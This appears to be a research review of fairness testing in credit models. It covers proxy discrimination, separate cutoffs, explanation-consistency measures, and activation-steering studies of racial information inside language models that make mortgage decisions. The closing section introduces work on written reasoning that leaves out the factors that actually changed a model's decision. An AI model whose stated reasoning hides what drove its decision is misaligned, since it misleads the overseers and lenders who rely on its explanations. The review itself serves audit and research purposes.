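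Lohaus and colleagues showed that such a network's decisions closely match those of a model that makes an ordinary prediction, guesses the person's gender, and adds a bonus for one gender. When they switched the guessed gender in the matching model, up to about 30 per cent of decisions changed. Retraining a network from a different random starting point changed only about 7 per cent, so chance variation in training can't explain most of the difference. The share would probably be smaller for a credit model, because a loan application usually reveals gender much less clearly than a photograph does.

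A lender looking for a less discriminatory alternative could choose this kind of model if it compares candidates only on accuracy and AIR. Lipton and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to add inputs that predict group but not the outcome. Screening the inputs for proxies reduces this risk, but checking them one at a time can miss combinations that together act as a proxy.

### Separate cutoffs for each group

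A lender can equalise approvals openly by giving each group its own cutoff. If it requires a score of 660 from one group and 620 from another, it will refuse an applicant with 640 from the first group and approve one with the same score from the second. The AIR could still be exactly 1.

Lipton and colleagues prove that separate cutoffs are the most accurate way to achieve a given ratio of approval rates if the lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying. Separate cutoffs also preserve the order within each group, so no woman loses her place to a less qualified woman because her hair is short. On the admissions data, the cutoffs brought the ratio close to 1, with accuracy less than one percentage point below that of the proxy method.

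In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) calculated such cutoffs for 301,536 credit scores from 2003. They compared a hypothetical lender's profits with the most it could earn by setting each racial group's cutoff purely for profit. A single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3 per cent of that maximum. Cutoffs that equalised approval rates earned 69.8 per cent, and cutoffs that equalised approvals among people who would repay earned 92.8 per cent. To equalise both kinds of error, the lender had to use two cutoffs per group, approving everyone above the higher one and holding a lottery for people in between.

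Equalising repayment rates among approved borrowers can also require different rules for each group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) starts with a credit-score rule under which 91 per cent of approved white applicants and 79 per cent of approved Black applicants repay. Its method brings both figures to 91 per cent and also equalises the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. Overall accuracy falls from 88.2 to 86.8 per cent. No cutoff can produce this result for white applicants, so the lender would have to refuse some of them while approving others with the same or lower scores.

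A US lender that set different cutoffs by race would be committing disparate treatment. Lohaus and colleagues note that in employment, Congress banned different cutoff scores by race or sex in 1991, even as a form of affirmative action. They argue that networks trained for parity also treat groups differently, though less visibly, and are therefore likely unlawful in many settings. That conclusion depends on courts caring more about how a model behaves than about whether anyone intended the behavior.

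### What finer tests can find

If a model applies different rules to two groups, some outcome test can reveal it. Two rules that gave every possible applicant the same decision would be equivalent in practice. So in a fixed scoring model, where the same inputs always produce the same score, different rules must give different decisions to at least one possible applicant. In the example with income and history, a tester who looks only at people with a high income and a short history will see the lender approve all 250 in group A and refuse all 250 in group B.

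A test can miss differences between groups it doesn't compare. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that approves only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the model approves half of men, half of women, half of Black applicants and half of white applicants. Separate comparisons by race and by sex therefore find no difference in approval rates, even though the model refuses every Black woman and every white man.

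Ten protected traits already produce 1,024 groups to compare, and many will contain too few people to measure. Kearns and colleagues prove that checking all the subgroups in a large class can be computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary machine-learning methods made the search practical on real data. A tester can't demand equal results for every conceivable subgroup, because the people an imperfect model misjudges are themselves a subgroup, and the model treats them worse than the people it gets right.

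Testing only subgroups defined by protected traits can miss the problem entirely. In the hiring simulation, the women who lose out are those with short hair, and hair length is not a legally protected trait. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, give a similar example of an employer that marks workers down for their height or weight when neither affects the job. Standard fairness measures compare protected groups with one another, so they may not detect this.

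A matched-pair test compares decisions on two applications that are alike except for the protected characteristic or a signal of it. It tests directly for different rules, but changing a group label has no effect if the model never receives the label. In the divided city, the tester would have to change the address from east to west without changing income or history. A tester who didn't suspect the address would use the same one in both applications and find no difference.

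*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) tries to avoid this problem by pairing people whose other details reflect their own group. It matches each woman to a man so that the total difference across all pairs is as small as possible, while the matched men remain typical of men in general. The paper tests this method on a new version of the hair-length model, which hired 30 per cent of 10,000 women and 27 per cent of 10,000 men. Despite these similar rates, the model rejected 715 women whose male counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 women whose male counterparts it rejected.

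The 715 women tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman, which suggested that hair length affected the model's decisions. But they had much less experience than the men they were matched with, so a different decision for a pair doesn't prove that the model treated the woman unfairly. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson could confirm the model's use of hair length because they had its formula, which gave hair length slightly more weight than experience.

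Hardt, Price and Srebro prove a stricter limit for tests that use only scores, repayment results and group. They construct two situations. In the first, the lender's score combines a person's financial activity with a trait that reveals group, such as the language they speak at home. In the second, the score is the person's income. They choose the numbers so that both scores have exactly the same statistical relationship to group and repayment. Any test that uses only those three facts must therefore judge the two scores alike, even though only the first profiles people by group.

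Even a tester who sees the applicants' details may be unable to tell the two formulas apart. If each applicant's income equals the other score, both formulas give the same result for everyone who applies. The results can differ only for someone whose income and other score are different, so the tester would have to invent an applicant with, say, the same income and a different home language.

### What comparing decisions can miss

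When one rule applies to everyone, comparing matched pairs can't show that different features decide the result in different groups. Suppose a lender approves anyone with either a high income or a long credit history. In one group of 1,000, 500 people have only the high income, 100 have only the long history, and 400 have neither. In another group, the first two numbers are reversed. The lender approves 60 per cent of both groups. Five in six approvals rest on income in the first group and on credit history in the second, but two people with the same income and history always get the same answer, whichever group they are in.

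Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018) describe this mathematically in *On the Direction of Discrimination*. They keep a model fixed and change the mix of people in one group until its results match the other group's. The two groups may still have quite different characteristics then.

Different explanations for two groups don't prove that a model uses different rules for them. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) includes "same outcome, different reasoning" in its classification of models. It also shows how the same rules can produce different explanations under feature attribution, which divides a model's score for one applicant among the input features. The paper's method measures each feature against a reference value. In its example, one applicant earns $60,000 and belongs to a group with an average income of $50,000. Another earns $62,000 and belongs to a group with an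 average of $55,000.

If the tester compares each applicant with their own group's average, income contributes 10 units to the first person's score and 7 to the second's, even though the model weighs income identically for both. If the tester uses $50,000 as the reference for both, income contributes 10 and 12 units, and the remaining difference reflects the second person's higher income. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) reports that models with similar outcome fairness can differ markedly in how much their explanations vary by group. Before calling such a difference discrimination, a tester would need to rule out the choice of reference value and real differences in applicants' finances as causes.

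Information about group inside a model is even harder to detect from its decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found language models whose mortgage decisions showed no racial bias but whose internal numbers differed between applications with Black-associated and white-associated names. If changing the name doesn't change the decision, even a perfect matched-pair test won't detect this difference, so the tester has to examine the internal numbers.

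## Do credit scoring models that pass outcome tests use different reasons for different groups?

Popoola and Sheppard's May 2026 study, which uses the category "same outcome, different reasoning", is the most direct attempt to answer this question. They trained neural networks on credit and income data, measured the usual gaps between groups, and checked whether similar people from different groups received the same prediction for similar reasons. According to the study, such people often didn't, even when the gaps were tiny. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a similar person and a similar reason.

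### Comparing the reasons for two predictions

Popoola and Sheppard pair each applicant with the most similar person in the other group who has the same true label, meaning the result recorded in the data (a good or bad credit risk, for instance). They judge similarity only on features they call financial, such as income and loan amount.

They then explain each person's score with integrated gradients, a kind of feature attribution for neural networks. The calculation starts from a reference applicant and moves in small steps towards the real one, changing every feature in proportion. At each step it measures how sensitive the score is to each feature. A feature's attribution is its average sensitivity along the way, multiplied by the total change in the feature:

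attribution of feature j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ between b and x

Here x is the applicant, b is the reference and f is the model's score. Suppose a model adds two points for each unit of income and one point for each year in a job. The reference applicant has 3 units of income and 4 years in the job, so scores 10. The real applicant has 5 of each, so scores 15. Income contributes 4 points of the 5-point difference, and years in the job contribute the other 1.

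Comparing people against different references can make one rule look like two, as the earlier example with average incomes showed. Popoola and Sheppard therefore measure both applicants in a pair against the same reference, which is the average of everyone in the first applicant's group who has the same label.

Finally, they rescale each person's list of attributions to a length of 1, so that only the relative importance of the features counts, and take half the distance between the two lists:

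consistency score = ½ × ‖u − v‖ = sin(θ/2)

The rescaled lists are u and v, and θ is the angle between them. Identical explanations score 0 and opposite ones score 1, so a lower score means more consistent reasons. If one person's result depends only on income and the other's only on credit history, the score is about 0.71. The drawback of rescaling is that a model that counted every feature half as much in one group could still score 0.

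Each applicant then falls into one of four "regimes":

| | Similar reasons | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Same prediction** | A: fair on both counts | B: hidden bias |
| **Different predictions** | C: only the result differs | D: unfair on both counts |

### The experiments

Popoola and Sheppard used four data sets. German Credit describes 1,000 borrowers, and Adult Income describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, including whether each earned more than $50,000. The mortgage data come from 2024 records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). The last data set simulates 10,000 applicants, with ten financial features, five proxies whose averages differ between groups, and five features of pure noise. They compared men with women in the first two data sets and white with non-white applicants in the mortgage data.

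They compared their own training method with six others. One was an ordinary network with no fairness constraint, and the other five aimed to equalise error rates between groups:

- The disparate impact remover alters the data before training so that features look more alike across groups.
- Post-processing, which Hardt, Price and Srebro devised, keeps the trained network and gives each group its own cutoffs.
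- The reductions method retrains a model repeatedly with different weights on its mistakes, and ends with a mixture of models.
- The Lagrangian method penalises the gap in error rates and adjusts the penalty as training goes on.
- Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to guess people's group from the first network's output, and penalises the first network when the guesses succeed.

Popoola and Sheppard's own method penalises both the gap in error rates between groups and inconsistent explanations. The table gives results for the two credit data sets. The error-rate gap is the larger of two gaps in approval rates, one among people with a good label and one among people with a bad label. The "B" columns give the share of applicants who got the same prediction as their match but for different reasons.

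| Method | Mortgage: error-rate gap | Mortgage: approval gap | Mortgage: B | German: error-rate gap | German: approval gap | German: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.006 | 0.028 | 50.7% | 0.210 | 0.085 | 67.9% |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.293 | 0.154 | 52.0% | 0.339 | 0.166 | 90.7% |
| Post-processing | 0.065 | 0.020 | 49.7% | 0.182 | 0.062 | 91.6% |
| Reductions | 0.045 | 0.017 | 50.8% | 0.212 | 0.083 | 89.9% |
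| Lagrangian | 0.005 | 0.027 | 51.5% | 0.252 | 0.108 | 68.0% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.005 | 0.027 | 52.7% | 0.135 | 0.038 | 71.4% |
| Popoola and Sheppard's method | 0.008 | 0.016 | 1.0% | 0.018 | 0.009 | 17.1% |

The clearest case is the ordinary network on the mortgage data. Its approval rates differed between groups by 2.8 percentage points and its error rates by less than one point. Yet about half the applicants received the same prediction as their match for different reasons. The network's average consistency score was 0.360, equivalent to an angle of about 42 degrees between the two explanations.

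On German Credit, the six comparison models had average scores between 0.536 and 0.561, compared with 0.208 for Popoola and Sheppard's method. On Adult Income, the ordinary network scored 0.478 and their method scored 0.083. They conclude that outcome tests can miss a kind of discrimination that lending law forbids but current bank guidance overlooks.

The paper's method scored best on consistency, which isn't surprising because it was the only one that trained for it. The size of the improvement on mortgage data is unclear, because the paper's text gives the new score as 0.26 and its results table gives 0.159. The same table lists the method's AUC on the mortgage data as 0.995, with a standard deviation of 0.078 over five test runs. An AUC can't exceed 1, so five results that average 0.995 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.01, and at least one of these figures must be wrong.

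### Many of the "fair" models were not fair on outcomes

To study models that pass outcome tests, researchers first need models that pass. Popoola and Sheppard tried five existing fairness methods on each of four data sets. In 13 of the 20 cases, the error-rate gap was larger than the ordinary network's. On the mortgage data, the disparate impact remover raised the gap from 0.006 to 0.293.

The most striking German Credit figures, with about 90 per cent of borrowers in regime B, come from three models with error-rate gaps between 0.18 and 0.34. Two of the three also predicted little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.512 and 0.569. The models may well have treated people inconsistently, but a lender would have rejected them before examining their explanations.

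The post-processing results are especially odd, probably because something went wrong in how the experiment applied or measured the method. Post-processing changes only the cutoffs, so the network's explanations should stay about the same, but on the simulated data the average score rose from 0.293 for the ordinary network to 0.601. The error-rate gap, which the method is meant to shrink, rose from 0.049 to 0.596. Post-processing also made the mortgage network's predictions much worse, even though that network had almost no gap to correct.

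In some cases, though, an existing method reduced both gaps but still did badly on consistency. The reductions method gives the clearest examples. On the simulated data, it cut the error-rate gap from 0.049 to 0.023 and the approval gap from 0.035 to 0.016, but put 98.5 per cent of people in regime B. On Adult Income, it cut the error-rate gap from 0.124 to 0.048 and the approval gap from 0.180 to 0.112, but put 93.4 per cent in regime B. Popoola and Sheppard suggest that such methods force matched people's predictions to agree without making the reasons agree, which hides unfairness that was previously visible. They could be right, but the method produces a mixture of models, and it isn't obvious which of them an explanation describes.

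### What each part of the training did

Popoola and Sheppard also trained four versions of their network on German Credit, adding the penalties separately and together. Their main measure of accuracy, F1, combines the share of the model's approvals that were correct with the share of good borrowers it approved.

| Penalties in training | F1 | Error-rate gap | Average consistency score | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
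| Wrong predictions only | 0.8205 | 0.2615 | 0.5784 | 70.5% |
| Wrong predictions and error-rate gap | 0.8401 | 0.3460 | 0.5700 | 71.4% |
| Wrong predictions and inconsistent explanations | 0.8235 | 0.0000 | 0.2329 | 21.0% |
| All three | 0.8352 | 0.0696 | 0.2360 | 23.3% |

They take the second row as evidence that training for fair outcomes doesn't make reasons consistent. But the penalty meant to shrink the error-rate gap widened it, so the row doesn't show what happens to the reasons when outcomes become fair.

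From the third row, they conclude that consistent reasons naturally lead to fair outcomes, because the error-rate gap disappeared without any penalty on it. There is a simpler explanation. Seven in ten people in German Credit are good risks. If a model approved everyone, 70 per cent of its approvals would be correct and it would find every good borrower, so its F1 would be:

F1 = (2 × 0.7 × 1) ÷ (0.7 + 1) = 0.8235

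This matches the third row to four decimal places. A model that approves everyone also has an error-rate gap of exactly zero. The network's outcomes were most likely equal because it had stopped distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones. Popoola and Sheppard found that heavier penalties on inconsistent explanations pushed the network towards giving everyone nearly the same prediction.

On this data set, F1 is a poor measure of how much performance a model loses when it is made fairer. The ordinary network scored 0.826 in the main experiment, barely above what a lender would get by approving everyone. Popoola and Sheppard's method scored 0.815, which they describe as a modest loss. AUC fell further, from 0.735 for the ordinary network to 0.693 for their method.

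### Is the mortgage result real?

The ordinary mortgage network could tell approved applications from refused ones almost perfectly, with a suspiciously high AUC of 0.998. By comparison, a logistic regression in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) misclassified about 17 per cent of non-Hispanic applications and about 19 per cent of Hispanic ones in New York mortgage records from 2017. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the older public records lack important facts such as debt relative to income, but the newer ones have gaps too. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) notes that HMDA data still left out credit scores as of 2022, and that they contain nothing about default or late payment.

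Without repayment records, the true label can only be something like the lender's own decision, which changes what the small error-rate gap means. Suppose a lender had refused many non-white applicants whom it should have approved. A model that copied the lender's decisions perfectly would have an error-rate gap of zero, because the copied mistakes would count as correct. The approval gap doesn't have this problem, since it uses only the model's decisions.

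Popoola and Sheppard also match only people with the same label, and the mortgage network predicted nearly every label correctly. Two matched people were therefore almost certain to get the same prediction, however different their applications were. Matching by label also excludes the pairs a fair lending examiner would most want to see, in which the lender approved one of two similar people and refused the other.

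The predictions may be near-perfect because the answer leaked into the inputs. Under the CFPB's *Reportable HMDA data regulatory and reporting overview reference chart* (2024), a lender enters "NA" for the interest rate, loan costs and origination charges on an application it has denied. A network with these columns could recognise denied applications by their missing values. *PaMIR* (2026), a collection of public data sets on loan defaults, describes a similar problem in a home-equity data set, where missing values and number formats were among the flaws that separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.953.

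This remains a suspicion. Popoola and Sheppard list six financial features for the mortgage data: income, debt-to-income ratio, property value, loan amount, loan term and loan-to-value ratio. The interest rate isn't among them, but these are the features used for matching, and the network may have had others. If a leak occurred, the differences in reasons could partly reflect which fields were blank, and would be weak evidence of how a lender's model scores applicants before the lender has made a decision.

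All six comparison models on the mortgage data also put roughly the same share of applicants in regime B, between 49.7 and 52.7 per cent. Their AUCs ranged from 0.744 to 0.998, so they can't all have been making predictions in the same way. The similar shares may therefore come from the data or the matching.

Other work on HMDA data gives better reason to think that an applicant's group can matter more in some cases than an average suggests. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) describes research by Babaei and colleagues in which race had little influence on predictions across all applications but a strong influence among applications for large loans. Atif and Giudici also left race out of four kinds of model and found that prediction errors still differed across racial groups in all four. They attribute this to differences between the groups in the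 lending data, and unequal errors do not by themselves show that a model uses different reasons for different groups.

### How one rule can look like two

Even with perfect data, the consistency score can be high when a model applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose a model gives one point each for a small loan, a good credit history and a long time in the same job. A man has a small loan and a good credit history, and a woman has a small loan and a long time in the same job. Both get two points, and both would still get two if they swapped places.

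Suppose the reference applicant has none of these advantages. The man's attributions are then (1, 1, 0) and the woman's are (1, 0, 1). Rescaling turns them into (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71), which are a distance of 1 apart, so the consistency score is 0.5. If loan size is the only feature used for matching, the man and woman match perfectly.

This could easily happen in the real experiment. On German Credit, Popoola and Sheppard matched people on loan amount, loan length, instalment rate, time at their present address, age, number of existing loans and number of dependants. The data also include credit history, savings and time in the current job, but the matching did not use them. Two borrowers counted as "similar" might therefore differ in some of the things lenders care about most.

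Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that a model which treats groups identically can score above zero if the matched people differ. They reply that match quality limits this error, and that they monitor it. But they measure match quality only on the financial features. In the example, the distance between matched people on those features is zero, and the score is still 0.5.

They could also reply that a model's reliance on other features is worth finding. If the man had earned his second point by living in a certain neighbourhood, a fair lending reviewer would want to know. Such reliance is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the model applies a different rule to each group. One way to check would be to also pair each applicant with a similar person in their *own* group. If those pairs scored just as high, group membership would not be the explanation.

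Neural networks add another complication because their rules are usually curved. An extra $10,000 of income might help an applicant a lot at $30,000 and hardly at all at $200,000. Popoola and Sheppard prove that if a feature has a different weight for each person in a pair, the pair's score will almost always be above zero. But in a curved model, the weights can differ just because the two people have different incomes.

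Popoola and Sheppard generated the labels in their simulated data from the ten financial features alone, using one formula for both groups. The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.992, so it must have learned something close to that formula. It still had an average score of 0.293 and put 38.9 per cent of people in regime B. Even their own method left 30.0 per cent there. The network may have used the proxies a little, but matching on ten features at once is difficult, and imperfect matches probably explain much of the difference. The mortgage network's score of 0.360 is less striking when compared with 0.293.

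The share in regime B also depends on the cutoff score at which the reasons count as different, and the geometry provides no natural cutoff. If the same cutoff applied to all four data sets, the reported averages and percentages would be compatible with any value from roughly 0.1 to 0.6, so the man and woman in the example, at 0.5, could fall on either side. Popoola and Sheppard also note that another attribution method might give different results.

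### Two earlier measures

*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, March 2026) explains each person's prediction twice, once against the average of each group, and measures how much the two explanations differ. Training a network to reduce this difference cut it from 0.190 to 0.066 on German Credit, without lowering F1. The difference also fell by about two thirds or more on Adult Income, a set of bank marketing records, and COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending.

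Across the study's 140 trained models, the gap in error rates accounted for only 5.9 per cent of the variation in the explanation gap. On COMPAS, several methods had the same error-rate gap of 0.023, but their explanation gaps ranged from 0.034 to 0.193. The correlation between the two gaps was 0.38 on German Credit and about zero on Adult Income.

These figures support the idea that equal error rates don't guarantee similar explanations. But they are weak evidence that the model applies different rules to different groups, because this measure compares one person against two references. The shared reference in the May paper removes this flaw.

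The March results have other problems. The ordinary network's explanation gap on COMPAS is 0.193 in the main comparison but 0.030 in a later test of the separate penalties. The later figure is lower than the improved network's score in the main comparison. The ordinary network's F1 on COMPAS, 0.967, is again suspiciously high. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, trained a network on the same number of COMPAS records and got 68.1 per cent of predictions right. A leak of the answer into the inputs would explain the difference.

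Wang and colleagues proposed a measure in 2024. They choose 50 people at random from each group and match each person with the most similar person in the other group, which gives 100 pairs. They explain every prediction with SHAP, a common attribution method. Then they test whether the two groups' explanations differ as a whole by shuffling people between the groups many times and checking how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. They consider the model unfair if the resulting p-value is 0.05 or less.

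Comparing whole collections avoids some false alarms. The man and woman in the earlier example wouldn't count against a model if each of their profiles were as common among the matched men as among the matched women. Wang and colleagues also match people on all the features in the data, which leaves less room for hidden differences within a pair.

To test the measure, Wang and colleagues built one fair and one unfair model on each of nine data sets. The fair models used only features with little correlation to group. Eight of the fair models had p-values between 0.943 and 1.000, while all nine unfair models had values of 0.012 or less. The ninth fair model, on German Credit, had a lower value of 0.525 but still passed comfortably. They had looked for 100 close pairs among only 200 people. When they searched all 1,000, the matches improved and the value rose to 0.708. They recommend having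 at least 1,000 people to search.

The p-values near 1 are unusual, since fair models in an ordinary test of this kind would have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Matching probably pushes the p-values up, because the matched groups are more alike than randomly shuffled ones. That reduces false alarms but may also hide small differences in reasoning.

The measure can also point to the features responsible. On simulated data, it picked out the group variable and the planted proxy in every run. On Adult Income, it always picked out sex and "relationship", a feature whose values include "husband" and "wife". Dropping the flagged features and retraining made the explanations more alike and reduced accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Dropping features may not always work in lending. Atif and Giudici cite credit research in which removing a feature didn't necessarily restore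 fairness, partly because correlated features took its place.

Wang and colleagues found clear cases in which outcomes differed between groups but reasons did not. An ordinaryneural network on COMPAS had a gap of 0.239 between racial groups in its predictions, but the test for different reasons gave a p-value of 0.619. On law school records, another network had a gap of 0.201 and a p-value of 0.422. These cases are the reverse of passing outcome tests while using different reasons for different groups.

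Their evidence about the latter is thinner. All nine models they built to be unfair had approval gaps above 0.10, their limit for fair outcomes, so comparing approval rates would have caught them. Two of the nine, including the one on German Credit, stayed below 0.10 on both of the study's error-rate measures, but they received sex as an input, which a lender would find by checking the list of inputs. A harder test would use a model that has equal approval rates but a different rule for each group, like the lender that judges one group on income and the other on credit history. The model would also infer group from a proxy instead of receiving it as an input.

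## Do language models with equal approval rates still carry racial information that could change decisions?

A language model is a neural network that continues text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Lenders seldom let one decide on its own who gets a loan. Tripathy and Buckmann explain that language models usually predict default less accurately than established credit models when the data is a table of numbers. They are better suited to reading documents. A lender might have one read a self-employed applicant's bank statements and pass a figure for "income stability" to an ordinary scoring model.

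Racial information can enter lending through the applicant's name, which the language model receives at the top of every statement even if the scoring model never does. If the name affects the stability figure, the scoring model will use that figure as if it described only the applicant's finances. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, warn that a language model's summary or risk flag could also sway a human underwriter. Researchers still tend to test language models by asking for the whole decision, because a yes or no is easier to measure than a slant in a summary.

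### Equal decisions on 1,500 pairs of applications

Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications for their May 2026 study. The applications in each pair had the same credit score range, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. Only the names differed. One came from a list of 15 Black-associated names and the other from a list of 15 white-associated names. The main model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had trained to follow instructions and avoid biased answers.

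The model could answer only A for approve or B for deny. A language model scores every possible next word, so Tripathy and Buckmann blocked all the other words and took the letter with the higher score as the decision. They used the gap between the two scores to measure the model's confidence.

Gemma approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black-associated names, for an AIR of 0.995. The name changed the decision in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white-associated name and 10 in favour of the Black-associated name. That split is consistent with chance (p = 0.83). A rough calculation from these pairs puts the true gap between half a percentage point in favour of Black-associated names and three quarters of a point in favour of white-associated ones. The model's confidence did not differ meaningfully by race either.

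In this experiment, Gemma passes both a comparison of approval rates and a matched-pair test. The 22 changed decisions show that a name can occasionally change the outcome. To find out whether race was the cause, a tester would need to know how many decisions change when both names come from the same group.

### Measuring the difference inside the model

Gemma processes an application in 48 stages called layers. At each layer, it updates a long list of numbers for each piece of the text. These lists are its internal representations. Tripathy and Buckmann examined the list for the last position in the application, because the model produces its answer from there. That list can reflect everything earlier in the text, including the name.

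For each pair, they subtracted the list for the white-associated name from the list for the Black-associated name. They did this at every layer and averaged the results over all the pairs:

difference at a layer = average of (Black-name representation − white-name representation)

The applications in a pair are identical except for the names, so only the names can cause the difference. Averaging removes much of what is specific to any one name and leaves what the 15 Black-associated names have in common. That could be race, but it could also include other differences between the two lists, such as how often the names appear in the model's training text.

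The length of this average difference grew from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies racial information as it works and suppresses it just before answering.

The raw lengths probably exaggerate both the rise and the fall in the difference. The difference was about 1 per cent of the size of the whole representation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so much of its growth between those layers must have come from the whole representation getting larger. Models of this type usually rescale the representation just before the output, which would shrink the difference along with everything else and could explain some of the fall. The paired representations were also slightly less alike in the last layer than before, which is hard to reconcile with the model erasing the difference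 there.

### Adding the difference back

To find out whether this information could affect a decision, Tripathy and Buckmann used activation steering, which means changing a model's internal numbers while it is working and seeing whether its answer changes:

new representation = original representation + strength × difference

Suppose a representation has only three numbers, and an application with a white-associated name produces (50, 20, 10). Suppose also that the average difference is (0.5, −0.2, 0.2), about 1 per cent of the size of the original. Adding it at a strength of 40 gives (70, 12, 18), and the model continues its calculation with those numbers in place of its own. Subtracting the difference moves the representation towards the white-associated names.

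They tried strengths from 5 to 40 at every second layer, on 100 random pairs. Gemma had approved 32 of the applications with white-associated names and 31 of the others. Adding the difference at layers 18 to 24 with a strength of 40 turned nearly all of the 32 approvals into denials. Adding it in early or late layers had little effect.

The decisions that changed mostly went from approval to denial. Subtracting the difference from denied applications with Black-associated names turned few of them into approvals, and adding it to denied applications with white-associated names did no better. The remaining test, which pushed approved applications with Black-associated names towards the white average, could help show whether any strong push leads to denial. However, the paper's text and its table of test conditions describe this test differently, so the result is unclear.

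Two other models gave different results. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also made equal decisions, and its internal difference also grew from layer to layer, but steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names, and in later layers. If Gemma's result is evidence of a hidden association between Black names and denial, Qwen's would seem to be evidence of something closer to the opposite. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also made equal decisions, but steering did not reliably reverse them. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model assigned less than half of its probability to A and B combined, so it was no longer answering the question properly.

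Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to identify what the difference in Gemma was. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a representation as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. Researchers can often match a feature to a recognisable idea. At four layers, Tripathy and Buckmann ranked the features by how much each varied with the race suggested by the name, after accounting for the credit details. The top features had no recognisable connection with race.

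The racial information may be spread over many features, or autoencoders with about 16,000 features may be too coarse to isolate it. The difference may also not be mainly about race. A reviewer who searches a model's features for race and finds nothing can't conclude that the model holds no racial information.

### Does a reversed decision mean that the model uses race?

At a strength of 40, the intervention adds 40 times the average difference between the groups, or about 40 per cent of the size of the whole representation. In ordinary use, a change of name adds the difference roughly once, and approval rates stayed equal across the 1,500 pairs.

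If the effect grew in proportion to the strength of the push, an ordinary name change would have a fortieth of the effect seen at full strength. That should probably have appeared as a small, steady gap in the model's confidence, but Tripathy and Buckmann found none. It seems more likely that the reversals happen because the push takes the model well outside its normal operating range.

A strong push to Gemma's internal numbers might also reverse decisions regardless of what information the push contains. Gemma denied about 73 per cent of the applications. If it tends to deny when those numbers become unusual, strong pushes would turn approvals into denials and rarely the reverse, which would look like a one-way racial effect.

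Tripathy and Buckmann addressed this with a placebo. They recalculated the difference from pairs of names in the same racial group, and steering with it reversed far fewer approvals. But the same-race differences were much shorter, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling the two kinds of difference to equal length. If the racial difference has a length of 100 and the placebo a length of 20, then at a strength of 40 the pushes have lengths of 4,000 and 800. The placebo would need a strength of 200 to match. This result is therefore good evidence that the two groups of names differ consistently inside the model, but weak evidence that racial content, rather than the size of the push, reversed the decisions.

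The same problem affects another of the paper's experiments, which took the differences from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24, where the model is sensitive to steering. The difference from layer 46 reversed every approval at a strength of only 10. The paper concludes that the late layers carry a real racial signal and not just accumulated noise. But the late differences are larger, so the same strength pushes the model harder, and the paper again reports no rescaling.

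Weakening some information inside a model and checking whether an existing gap shrinks is a more direct test of whether the model normally uses that information. Cook and Kazinnik did something close to this with five open models from 2024. They gave each model 197 simulated mortgage applications, once with the applicant described as Black and once as white, and asked what interest rate to charge. All five recommended higher rates for the Black applicants on average, by 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points. The researchers then used sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white" to find a direction associated with race in each model's internal numbers. Small adjustments along that direction reduced the gaps by about a third on average, and by about 70 per cent in the best case.

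This is better evidence that internal racial information affects ordinary answers, though the reductions are probably somewhat overstated, because Cook and Kazinnik chose the best correction strength for each model and prompt using the same applications they used to measure the improvement. They also adjusted only one race's applications at a time. A lender using this correction would have to know each applicant's race and change the calculation because of it, which looks a lot like disparate treatment.

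Gemma had no racial gap in approvals to shrink. The evidence suggests that the model holds information about race that doesn't affect its ordinary decisions overall, which is the weakest of the three senses of reasoning differently. However, Tripathy and Buckmann found that changing its instructions or training it a little further could produce racial gaps in its approvals. A lender that changes a model's instructions or retrains it therefore can't rely on the model having passed an earlier test.

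### Testing the decisions and the internal numbers

Tripathy and Buckmann propose that lenders and regulators test language models at two levels. An ordinary audit would compare decisions. The model's supplier would then calculate the model's internal differences for characteristics such as race, gender and age, add them at the layers where decisions are most sensitive, and show that outcomes don't change systematically. They also want to test whether equal treatment survives hostile instructions, further training and design changes. They aim the proposal mainly at British and European rules, while the revised US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI.

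The proposal needs a standard strength for the push, because a supplier could pass by choosing a weak one and a regulator could probably fail almost any model by choosing a strong one. Requiring a comparison with unrelated pushes of the same strength would help, because a model would then fail only if group information had an unusually large effect.

Steering produced no reliable reversals in Llama, so the model might pass the test, but only because it had stopped giving coherent answers. Tripathy and Buckmann warn against treating the lack of reversals as a sign of robustness. The test also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so a lender that rents a closed model would have to rely on the supplier to run the test.

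### Written reasoning that omits what changed the decision

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. A lender might hope to check this text for improper reasons, which would be much easier than examining the model's internal numbers. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that change decisions without appearing as reasons in that text.

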